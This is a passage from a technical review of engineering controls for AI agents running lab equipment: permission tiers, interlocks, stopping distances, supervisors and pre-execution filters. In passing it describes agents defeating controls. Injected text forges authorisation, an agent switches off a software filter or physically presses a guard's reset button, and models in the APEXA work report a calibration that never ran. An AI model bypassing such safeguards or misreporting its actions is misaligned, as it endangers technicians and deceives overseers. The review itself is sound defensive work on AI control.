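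A developer can also make a command available only under certain conditions. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, built a filter that shows an agent a risky tool only if the tool is a necessary step towards the goal and a trusted source has confirmed authorisation. On the bench, "heat" might be listed only when the airflow sensor shows that the fan is running. Unlike a guard model, which judges a call after the agent has attempted it, the filter removes the call beforehand. In simulated tests, it stopped every injected instruction aimed at a withheld tool, and the agents still completed their authorised tasks. The protection collapsed when the researchers let injected text forge the authorisation, so the fan signal has to come from the sensor, not from anything the model has read.

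### A sputtering machine with three permission tiers

The most detailed example on real equipment comes from Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*. They connected a Claude agent to a sputtering system, a vacuum chamber in which an electrical discharge knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle elsewhere as a thin film. The agent had to make mirrors for X-rays from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. It had access to the machine through a set of 17 tools:

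| Tier | Tools added | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Inspect the devices, alarms, logs and recipes |
| Recipe | 4 | Check, upload, start and abort a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Send a command directly to a device |

Five mechanisms in the machine's control software enforce the tiers:

1. The server that agents connect to doesn't start without a specific licence.
2. Each agent has a key that carries one tier.
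3. Ceilings set for the whole installation override the keys. If the laboratory disallows the Manual tier, a Manual key works only as a Recipe key.
4. The server checks every command against the key's tier, and a command above that tier fails before it reaches the hardware.
5. The part of the program that drives the hardware applies the same interlocks to the agent as to a person at the operator's panel.

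Penkov and colleagues describe the agent's capability as "bounded by construction rather than by instruction". For example, the control software refused three uploads because an operator had left the software in local mode. The agent's instructions told it to stop in such a case. It kept checking whether remote mode was back, but the software still blocked the uploads.

The agent was still useful with only a Recipe key. The layer pairs in its first two mirrors were about 20% too thick because the laboratory's record of deposition rates was wrong. After it received the measurements and corrected its recipe, the error fell to 2.26% and then to 0.79%, both within the researchers' 3% passing threshold.

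However, the key removed less than the table suggests, because a recipe can switch on power supplies and move the sample holder. When something went wrong, the agent diagnosed it with short test recipes instead of device commands. The laboratory still benefited because the agent had to express every action as a recipe, which a program can check and a person can read.

Nobody tried to break the protection, and Penkov and colleagues don't claim that it would withstand an attack. Several process rules existed only as written policy, which makes them administrative controls. They include limits on how fast the power may rise and how long a run may last, and a requirement that a person approve new materials.

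Some calls failed silently. The software accepted one form of the manual command but discarded it without logging anything, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off. Treating a supply as off when it was on would be more dangerous. The proposed remedy is to read the device's state after every command, but the agent's readings of the power supplies were out of date, and during the first run it couldn't detect that there was no discharge.

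Aborting a run took about 30 seconds, although the command returned long before the shutdown finished. An open dialogue box could stall the shutdown until a person closed it. On the chemistry bench, a 500-watt hotplate would supply 15 kilojoules in 30 seconds, enough to evaporate 50 millilitres of boiling hexane if all the heat went into it. An "abort" tool therefore cannot replace a cut-out on the heater.

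Permissions also rely on an accurate description of the machine. The configuration file had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped, so recipes that were correct according to the file would have opened the wrong valve. One of the researchers noticed this before the agent used the real chamber. Confusing argon and nitrogen is fairly low-risk, but the same error with oxygen and hydrogen could cause an explosion, and no permission tier would prevent it.

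Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. The paper discloses this and lists 16 defects found during the work, many of them in the company's products, but the account of the five mechanisms still comes from someone whose company sells them.

### Advice from an X-ray facility

The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, produces X-rays for many experiments at once. Staff there have connected agents to several of its instruments. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on this experience to advise treating an agent as a fallible operator. They therefore warn, "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries."

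The limits belong in the instrument's firmware or control software where possible, and otherwise in the tools' code. They should cover how far and how fast parts may move, how long an exposure may last, and which combinations of instrument states are forbidden. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware.

Du and colleagues also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent can only read values through it, and staff open individual channels for writing when a task requires them. Changing the agent's code cannot lift this restriction, so the agent can't get around a missing command by writing a program that opens its own connection.

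They advise giving agents tools that carry out whole procedures instead of single movements. An agent that needs a picture can call a command to acquire an image at a given location, and tested code moves the motors and operates the shutter. Staff can keep direct access to devices as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and setup. This is practical, but whoever configures the agent has to make sure that direct access is disabled during ordinary work.

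The approach is harder to apply to the particle accelerator that supplies the X-rays. An experimental station is a natural unit, so an agent can have access to only one station. The accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and every experiment depends on it. Most of the agents' work there is read-only, and they can write only to approved channels within set limits.

This advice comes from engineers and does not include a comparison of accident rates, but other designers have reached similar conclusions. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) recommends that an agent's tools be read-only, limited to simulation, or able to make only small, reversible changes. A trapped-ion laboratory withholds its oven and gas doser from the model.

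### What removal costs

Removing hazards and withholding capabilities can make an agent less useful, though how much varies a lot. In the Toronto campaign, the software refused or deferred only 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, mostly for mundane reasons such as a sample already being in the queue. The agent's usefulness was limited more by its having no means of preparing a reaction, so people had to prepare all 28. A laboratory that wants to save its chemists' time may find this limitation unacceptable.

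Restrictions also tend to loosen. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections into the Toronto instrument, the researcher raised it to 30 so that every sample could be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, outside the approval process. The campaign used exactly 20 injections. The limit was there to ration measurements, so raising it endangered nobody, but a temperature limit stored in the same way would have been just as easy to raise. People will sometimes have good reasons to change a limit, and they are more likely to bypass the approval process if the laboratory gives them no proper way to make the change. A ceiling for the whole installation, like the one on the sputtering machine, at least prevents people from exceeding it just by issuing a more permissive key.

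Hazards can also return through combinations of permitted actions. Uncapping the solvent and running the hotplate are each safe alone but dangerous together. Iyer and Babu rate each tool by itself and acknowledge that this misses tools that are dangerous only in sequence. Checking combinations by hand soon becomes impractical, since an agent with 12 commands has 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. It's often easier to keep the hazards physically apart, for example by placing the solvent where the arm can't reach it while a flask is being heated.

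Here is what several removals would leave the bench agent able to do:

| Removal | Tasks that survive | Tasks lost | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water replaces the flammable solvent | Recrystallising powders that dissolve in hot water | Recrystallising most other organic powders | Scalds |
| At most 1 millilitre of solvent on the bench | Comparing solvents and cooling rates | Purifying a useful amount in one batch | A small fire |
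| Water bath replaces the hotplate | Recrystallisation at 70 °C | Anything that needs more than about 95 °C | Sparks, or a bath that runs dry |
| Class I arm | Moving flasks and vials | Lifting heavy containers, fast work | Spills and wrong mixtures |
| No heating command | Weighing, dissolving at room temperature, filtering | Recrystallisation, unless a technician switches on the heat | Solvent near other sources of ignition |
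| One fixed heating recipe | Recrystallisation from one approved solvent | Trying new temperatures or solvents | The wrong liquid in the flask |
| Acid waste kept out of reach | Everything that produces only solvent waste | Work that needs acid | Someone moving the acid back |

A designer who starts from the tasks can often find something to remove with almost no loss of usefulness. The water bath and the separate acid waste do not interfere with this agent's main job, so there is little reason not to adopt both. Removing the heating command would be excessive if the laboratory bought the agent for recrystallisation. The fixed recipe is a reasonable compromise for routine work but a poor one for research, where the chemist is often trying to find the right temperature.

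If the laboratory needs 50-millilitre batches from a flammable solvent, it has to use the solvent and heat together, so it also needs a way to cut off the heat when the plan or the equipment goes wrong.

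## Interlocks, protective stops and motion limits

The thermal cut-out on the bench's hotplate works in four steps. A sensor, here a probe fixed to the plate, measures the temperature. Safety-rated logic compares the reading with a limit. If the reading exceeds the limit, an actuator cut-off, usually a pair of relays in the supply line, removes the power. The hotplate then enters its safe state, off and cooling.

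Designers build the chain so that most faults cause a stop. The relays need a current to stay closed, so a broken wire or a dead power supply opens them and turns off the heater. A probe that comes loose from its cable gives an impossible reading, which the logic handles like an over-temperature. Relay contacts can weld shut, so designers put two relays in series, and after each stop the logic checks that both have opened. If one is stuck, the heater can't restart until somebody replaces that relay.

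### A channel the planner cannot write to

The planning model sends "70 °C" to the hotplate's ordinary controller. The cut-out has its own probe, logic and relays, and takes no input from the model or that controller. The model can read the cut-out's status and report to the chemist why the run stopped, but no command can raise the limit, clear a trip or close a relay. A technician must do these at the bench, with a key or a button.

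If the model could change the cut-out's temperature limit, both protections could fail for the same reason. A model that misidentified the flask's contents as water might treat a low limit as unnecessary and raise it to finish the job.

Timing is another reason for a separate channel. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safeguard can cover an agent, because the relevant information arrives at different times. Before the agent senses its surroundings, a check can compare the plan with the user's intent and the rules. Once sensor data is available, a second check can decide whether the system is approved for those surroundings. A third check, on whether the arm is moving too fast for its distance from a person's hand, is possible only during the movement, so it has to run at the speed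 of the control loop.

A model that looks at the room continuously could have all this information too, but a large model is too slow for the last stage, and engineers can't verify it as they can a relay. These are better reasons for separate hardware than the claim by Bensalem and colleagues that such a model would only have rebuilt the three stages inside one component. They may be right, but that doesn't show that the stages need separate hardware.

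Agility Robotics has built a chain of this kind into Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the chain includes an emergency-stop button, a safety-rated industrial controller and a communication protocol designed for safety signals.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target that had to be in place first. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

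*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how six patients received massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three died as a result. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets, and the software did not register the correction. The patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose.

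The Therac-20 had the same programming error, but there the error only blew fuses and injured nobody, because the machine's hardware interlocks worked independently of the software.

A different error caused the last accident. The software added one to a one-byte counter on each pass through a setup routine, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. A byte can hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The manufacturer eventually added independent hardware protection.

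Safeguards can include software, and many certified safety controllers run on it. The mistake in the Therac-25 was that the same program operated the machine and protected the patient. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it removes a thermal cut-out because its new AI model is very good at chemistry.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Engineers grade a safeguard by how rarely it fails dangerously, meaning that it can no longer act when needed. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems of machinery, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, of which machinery normally needs only the first three. For safeguards that act often or continuously, the two scales correspond roughly as follows:

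| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level | Average time to a dangerous failure at the worst permitted rate, with 2,000 hours of use a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 5 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 50 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | about 170 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 500 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 5,000 years |

The 500-year figure means that in a fleet of 500 such robots, about one a year would lose its protective stop, not that any relay lasts 500 years. The failure can injure someone only if a person is in danger before somebody finds the fault.

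Engineers rate a safeguard that rarely has to act, such as the thermal cut-out, by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. SIL 1 allows a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, SIL 2 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and SIL 3 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

If Gemini 3 Pro underestimated serious dangers on a real bench as often as in Sun and colleagues' tests (22.9%), its failure rate would be more than twice the loosest SIL 1 limit of 10%. A newer model might get under 10%, but a low failure rate alone doesn't qualify a safeguard for a safety level. The standards also require evidence of how the designers developed the safeguard, which faults it can tolerate and how it detects them. For example, Category 3 in ISO 13849, an architecture often used with PL d, requires that no single fault disable the safety function.

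The failure rates count random hardware failures. They don't count cases where an engineer set a limit too high or a working camera fails to recognise a person. A robot rated PL d can therefore be dangerous every day if its sensor points in the wrong direction.

### Standards for fixed robots and for balancing ones

Part 1 of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard that defines Class I, covers the robot, and part 2 covers complete systems that include it. In the 2025 revision, part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and part 2 from 72 to 223, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Much of the growth comes from more explicit wording. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the revision states what careful readers of the 2011 edition had to infer, such as safety factors for lifting and for moving a load.

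The US version, R15.06-2025, has clearer functional-safety requirements and now includes the guidance for robots that share space with people, as Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported. It also replaces the term "safety-rated monitored stop" with "monitored standstill". In this mode, the robot holds still with its motors powered while someone is close, and the safety system cuts the power if the robot moves.

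These standards fit an arm bolted to a bench much better than a robot on two legs. The IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when standing still. In the proposal for a new standard, ISO wrote that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

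The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It was a working draft in June 2025. ISO's *Robotics* now lists it as a committee draft, and the committee's members are being consulted on it. A public draft and a final vote normally come next, so manufacturers can't yet certify a humanoid against it.

Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would have limited use in a chemistry laboratory. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out hazards from potentially explosive vapours and from handling acids and bases. A humanoid that carried the bench's solvent and waste bottles would encounter both.

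Humanoid robots are ahead of the standards for them. In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, designed to work near people without the barriers earlier Digits needed. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) says the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary. NVIDIA, which supplies computing hardware for Digit's human detection, says the two companies will check the system against IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 before an outside body certifies it. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

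### How far away the sensor has to be

A protective stop is useful only if the machine stops before the person arrives. For many years, engineers calculated the necessary distance from the standard ISO 13855 as

S = K × T + C

S is the distance between the point of detection and the danger. K is the speed of approach, 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. T is the time from detection until the danger has stopped. C allows for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it reacts, for example 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm.

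If the bench's arm stops half a second after a scanner detects the technician, S is 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85, or 1.65 metres. If the scanner's signal instead goes to the planning model, which takes two seconds to decide on a stop, S becomes 1.6 × 2 + 0.85, or 4.05 metres, even if the arm then halts instantly. That is more empty floor than most laboratories have around a bench.

The current edition, from November 2024, has a longer formula. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives it as

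S = K × T + D_DS + Z

D_DS is the reaching distance, which replaces C. Z collects allowances for things like measurement error and fading brakes. The walking speed and the 0.85 metres for an arm are still in use, so the results of 1.65 and 4.05 metres remain correct only if Z is zero. With a camera system it isn't. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through an example with a robot and an overhead sensor:

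| Case | T | Reaching distance | Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench arm with a fast stop | 0.5 s | 0.85 m | 0 | 1.65 m |
| Bench arm stopped by the model | 2 s | 0.85 m | 0 | 4.05 m |
| Overhead sensor that reliably detects only a whole body | 0.3 s | 0.85 m | 0.25 m | 1.58 m |
| Overhead sensor that can detect an upper arm | 0.3 s | 0.388 m | 0.105 m | 0.973 m |

Adding the 0.25 metres from the third row to the bench's figures gives 1.90 and 4.30 metres. The last row shows that a finer-resolution sensor can save as much space as a faster stop, because it detects a person's arm before their body arrives.

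T must include the time taken by the safety electronics and the braking, plus a tolerance. Engineers who measure it take the highest of ten results. This is reasonable for a brake, which takes about the same time on each trial, but not for a language model. If one response in 20 takes longer than two seconds, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten trials will finish sooner, in which case the engineer would record a value that the model regularly exceeds.

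When the machine moves, the new edition adds the distance the machine travels while stopping to S. A mobile robot moving at 1 metre per second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop over 0.4 seconds travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres during braking, which adds 0.3 metres to S.

### Limiting motion with a control barrier function

Stopping the arm whenever someone comes within 1.65 metres would interrupt the work often. A control barrier function is a mathematical rule that slows the machine gradually instead. It starts from a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. For distance from a person, this can be

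h = d − d_min

where d is the current distance and d_min the smallest one the designer allows. The rule limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how fast the robot may approach for a given h. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, then h shrinks at the rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ α × h. With d = 1.2 metres, d_min = 0.5 metres and α = 1 per second, the cap is 0.7 metres per second. At a distance of 0.6 metres, the cap is 0.1 metres per second. A robot that always moves at the cap keeps getting closer to the boundary but never crosses it, because h falls as h₀e^(−αt).

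The rule acts as a filter on the planner's commands. At a distance of 1.2 metres, it passes a command of 0.3 metres per second unchanged but reduces a command of 1.0 to 0.7, the nearest permitted speed. The filter works the same way however reliable the model is.

A larger α allows faster work but requires harder braking. A robot moving at the cap has to decelerate at α²h, which is 0.7 metres per second squared in the example. With α = 5, the cap rises to 3.5 metres per second, but the required deceleration rises to 17.5 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity. The proof assumes that the motors can deliver whatever the rule requires.

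It also assumes that d is correct. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the robot can come within 0.2 metres of the person while it measures a safe 0.5. If the technician walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from 1.2 metres away, their closing speed must not exceed 0.7 metres per second, so the robot would have to retreat at 0.9, and an arm bolted to a bench soon runs out of room. Bensalem and colleagues note more generally that the guarantees of control barrier functions weaken when assumptions about the environment fail during operation.

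A proof about the rule also doesn't protect against a fault in the computer that runs it. If the filter is an ordinary program on the planner's computer, an agent that can run code there may be able to switch it off. To count as an engineering control, the filter must run in the motor controller or on a safety-rated processor, with d_min and α stored where the agent can't change them.

### A supervisor over an untrusted planner

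Barrier functions and cut-outs each enforce one limit, while a runtime supervisor monitors the whole system and takes control from the planner when something looks wrong. The planner can be complex because the supervisor's fallback, such as slowing down or stopping, is simple and doesn't rely on the planner.

Gianpiero Negri, who heads robot safety at Amazon Robotics, presented one such design in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (March 2026). He starts with a warehouse robot that carries shelves among people at up to 2 metres per second. In the baseline version, a learned perception system feeds a path planner and a motion controller, and the safety logic has two settings, normal and emergency stop.

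The proposed supervisor sits between the human operator and the robot's navigation software, and has three parts. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, slow responses, failing sensors and a gradual decline in accuracy. A state predictor estimates what will happen next. A decision engine selects a graduated response, from a change of mode or a lower speed to an emergency stop. For example, if the monitor detects unreliable perception, the robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within two seconds. The design also limits the robot to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre.

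The graduated response is an improvement because a supervisor that can only stop the robot must either stop too often or wait too long. But it still depends on detecting people. One requirement is that perception detect at least 98% of hazards in a test of 50,000 scenarios, which allows 1,000 misses. If the same rate held in the warehouse, 20 of every 1,000 dangerous encounters would go undetected. At that miss rate, it would hardly matter whether the logic behind the sensor fails once in a million hours or once in ten million.

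Negri describes the framework as still in development. A 30-day pilot with ten robots and a six-month trial with 120 had not been scheduled, so there is no evidence yet that the supervisor prevents injuries. The slides list all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but this describes what the design is supposed to do.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related prototype that uses a language model only during design, to turn the text of ISO 13849 into a distance rule that engineers can check. On the robot, two identical computer boards apply the rule with fixed logic. Each can trigger the stop on its own, so the stop still works if one board crashes. Huang and colleagues have not certified the system, and they rightly call it a path towards Category 3 and PL d. A neural network still has to find the person in the image, and if both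 boards run the same network, both will overlook the same person.

A supervisor also has to be coordinated with the model it supervises. Nowaczyk warns that systems with a fast safety layer and a slow reasoning layer usually fail in the coordination between the two, for example when it is unclear which layer has authority. On the bench, the designer should decide in advance what happens to the plan after a protective stop, because a model that receives only the information that its last command failed may send it again.

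### Working safeguards that protect against the wrong thing

Suppose the laboratory sets its thermal cut-out to 150 °C, a safe limit for hexane vapour. A chemist then asks for a recrystallisation from carbon disulfide, whose vapour can ignite on a surface at about 100 °C. The bench catches fire even though every part of the cut-out works. Distance and temperature limits would also fail to detect the nitric acid in the waste bottle, even if they worked as designed.

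The stopping-distance formula has similar limits. ISO 13855 doesn't consider people who run, jump or fall, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a half-second stop, but the formula allows for only 0.8. The standard also excludes heat, fumes and ejected liquids, so a technician at the correct distance from the arm could still be splashed with acid.

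Sensors also miss people in ways that no component test would reveal. In scenarios that Negri analysed, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just as someone steps into the gap. The perception system fails to recognise people in yellow vests because its training images did not include them. New lighting reduces its accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. A warehouse designed for 20 robots operates 50, which raises the response time from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, each robot then travels about 0.3 metres further before it reacts.

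In another scenario, radio interference blocks the emergency-stop signal, and nobody knows because the robot doesn't have to confirm receipt. The proposal would require confirmation within 10 milliseconds and up to three repeats of the signal. This is a good remedy for a mobile robot, but a fixed bench can use a wired stop, which also stops the machine if the wire breaks.

### When stopping is dangerous

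Cutting the power makes a hotplate safe, but it makes a humanoid robot fall over. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, roughly 1,500 times the energy of a Class I arm at full speed. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but the technician who pressed the emergency stop may be standing close enough to be hit. ISO 13855 doesn't cover this hazard because it excludes falls under gravity.

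A Category 0 stop removes power at once, while a Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop before removing power. (These stop categories are separate from Category 3 in ISO 13849.) Digit uses a Category 1 stop. Its motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The safe state therefore depends on working motors, a balance program and a charged battery. If one of these has failed, a controlled stop may be impossible. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels, and pose a bigger safety risk.

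An emergency stop that cuts all power is simple to wire but may cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. A robot arm will drop its flask if its gripper needs power to stay closed, so a designer should choose a gripper that a spring holds shut. If the agent runs a reaction that gives off heat, the emergency stop should leave the cooling pump and the extractor fan running. The designer has to choose a safe state for each piece of equipment and check that the combination is safe as well.

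### Needless stops and defeated guards

A protective stop that triggers without reason wastes time, and people learn to work around it. In Tyler, Texas, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a patient an overdose and then paused with the message "Malfunction 54". The machine often paused for trivial faults, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

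Restarting is also risky. In one of Negri's scenarios, the robot stops for a person, then moves again once its perception confidence is high enough, even though the person is still 0.8 metres away. Requiring a technician to press a reset button avoids this, but the button becomes more of a nuisance with every false alarm.

Many people go further and disable the guard, for example by taping a magnet over the interlock's switch. Even an interlock rated PL d then gives no protection. A 2006 survey of metalworking companies, published by the federation of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, estimated that about 37% of the protective devices on their machines were bypassed some or all of the time. The survey is old and relied on what safety specialists reported about machines they knew. But even if the true share were a third of that, tampering would be a far more common cause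 of failure than the random faults that performance levels account for.

In a more recent German study of why people do this, researchers at the insurers' institute for occupational safety had volunteers share an assembly job with a robot in virtual reality, with a three-dimensional sensor zone around the robot. Cautious people kept extra distance. Others took the quickest route and accepted entering the zone occasionally if it delayed them only a little. DGUV therefore recommends fitting the zone closely around the danger, with no corners sticking out into people's natural path. Floor markings combined with a warning area also reduced unintended entries. A cone-shaped zone that is widest at the floor would probably detect people's legs more often, giving them more reason to bypass it.

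An embodied agent could defeat a guard too. An arm that can move flasks can also push a door switch or rest a bottle on a reset button, and the model controlling it might do this to finish a batch after a hotplate has stopped, without intending any harm. Withholding the software commands to override the guard doesn't prevent this. The designer has to assume that the arm, like a worker in a hurry, may try to bypass the guard, and mount switches, reset buttons and sensors where it can't reach them. Coded switches, which respond only to their matching part, are harder for an arm or a worker to fool than a plain button.

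## Sandboxes and checks before an action runs

An interlock reacts to what is happening on the bench, and by then the agent may already have mixed a solvent into an acid. A pre-execution check runs while the action is still text, so it can cover the whole plan, including which liquids the agent is about to combine.

On the chemistry bench, such a check could work like this:

1. The agent proposes an action or a script, such as "pour flask 3 into waste bottle B".
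2. A program outside the agent looks up the current state: what the flask and the bottle contain, whether another job is running, whether the fan is on.
3. The program compares the proposal with coded rules, or runs it in a simulator and checks each simulated step.
4. If everything passes, the program sends exactly that proposal to the equipment. Otherwise it returns an error, so that the agent can revise its plan, or it asks a person.
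5. Sensors confirm that the equipment did what the proposal described.

Checking an action before it runs protects the technician only if the agent has no other route to the equipment. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent runs on a separate computer from the experiment controls and can't reach the instrument drivers. A fixed program checks that no other job is waiting and that every number is within its allowed range, then puts a job file in a shared folder, where the control computer picks it up. The agent may read the control code, but a person has to approve any change to it.

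The Toronto campaign in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* used a chain of checks on several computers. The checks refused or deferred 12 requests. Software on the laboratory server stopped nine, and a separate service on the instrument's own computer stopped the other three. One refusal came before the researcher had enabled the agent to run anything, and the agent then posted its request for the researcher to review. None of the checks screened for chemical hazards. The emergency stop was never used, so the campaign did not test it.

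The last step, confirmation, matters because an agent's account of what happened can be false. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe *APEXA*, a system for analysing X-ray data at Argonne. They found that leading models sometimes wrote a complete report, including file sizes, on a calibration that had never run. Their software now withholds any answer that contains a tool call if no tool ran. On the bench, the equivalent mistake would be to report that the heater is off after the "off" command was lost.

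### Gloveboxes, fences and trial runs

A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps an agent's actions from causing harm outside it. It can be physical, such as a glovebox, which is a sealed cabinet that people reach into through built-in gloves. If the bench were inside a glovebox filled with nitrogen, hot solvent vapour couldn't burn because there would be no oxygen. A fenced cell with an interlocked door keeps the technician away from the arm. Both work without any information about the agent's plan.

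But physical containment has to fit the hazard. Nitrogen would not prevent the waste-bottle accident, since nitric acid supplies its own oxygen, and the gas from the reaction could burst a sealed cabinet. *Safe-SDL* recommends rupture disks and relief valves for pressure vessels, because they open at a set pressure even if the whole control system has failed. For biology laboratories, it lists air filters and pressure differences that keep air flowing from clean areas towards contaminated ones. Containment also slows the work, because somebody has to bring the powder in and take the crystals out. Something could escape during each transfer.

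A wrong action does no harm in a simulated trial run, but once the check has approved an action, the real version runs with nothing to contain it. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe a Google system called VERID. It maintains a digital twin, which is a software model of the equipment, and updates it from command records and sensor readings. Before each block of commands runs on the equipment, VERID copies the twin and tests the commands on the copy. In one case, the agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips.

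A coded rule such as "never above 150 °C" needs no simulation. It compares a number in the command with a limit, which is fast and easy to inspect. But a script may compute its temperatures as it runs, so the number may not appear in its text. For scripts, it makes sense to apply the rules to a simulated run.

### The ion-trap system

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly documented system of this kind. The equipment, at Duke University, uses electric fields to hold two charged particles, a calcium ion and a molecular ion, in a vacuum, and lasers to cool and measure them. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrote the control programs itself instead of choosing from a list of ready-made routines. This flexibility is useful for research, but it means nobody can review the possible commands in advance.

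Every tool call goes to a filter, and no call reaches the equipment without a token from the filter. Each token permits one call with exactly the contents that the filter reviewed. On the chemistry bench, a token for heating to 70 °C would not permit heating to 90 °C or a second run at 70 °C.

The filter issues tokens automatically if a script passes two reviews. The first scans the code for forbidden constructs. The second runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer and lists every operation the script would perform on the hardware. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits the operator has set for that device, and blocks the call if any value exceeds its limit.

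The filter blocks a call and refers it to a person if the script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, or if the simulator is unavailable. Because the filter blocks by default, an oversight by the operator usually causes an interruption instead of damaging a laser or an amplifier.

Some actions always need a person's approval, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. A person must also approve calls to instruments that the simulator doesn't model, such as the generator that drives a magnetic coil. Human approval tokens can cover repeated use, and the operator can revoke them.

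Two especially hazardous devices are off limits to the agent. The gas doser, which lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, appears in the simulated run, but the settings mark it as forbidden, so any script that operates it fails. The oven that supplies calcium atoms runs from a separate power supply that isn't connected to the agent. The oven is better protected, because a wrong setting could make the doser available, while the agent would need a physical connection to control the oven.

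The researchers tested the filter on a second ion-trap system, at the University of Maryland, where it approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. This result makes an underlying false-rejection rate above about 0.5% unlikely for work of this type. Another test used over a thousand more scripts to try to defeat the filter. The filter rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, and the test also showed where its protection ends. Wang and colleagues designed it for an agent that makes mistakes, not for a determined attacker. They plan to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code, which would make the filter more likely to reject harmless code and less likely to admit dangerous code.

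Wang and colleagues attribute the clean result to keeping language models out of the decision. This explains why the filter is consistent, but a fixed rule can also consistently reject legitimate work. The filter is designed to reject scripts that choose their next operation based on a measurement, because the simulator returns only one result per measurement and so follows only one path. A script with ten yes-or-no measurements has up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) paths. None of the study's calibrations needed such choices, but other experiments do.

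The filter stores the scripts it has approved so that it doesn't have to simulate them again. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old approvals remain valid until the operator cancels them by hand. This engineering control therefore also depends on an administrative control, which a busy operator could forget to carry out.

### Why it checks limits and not the experiment

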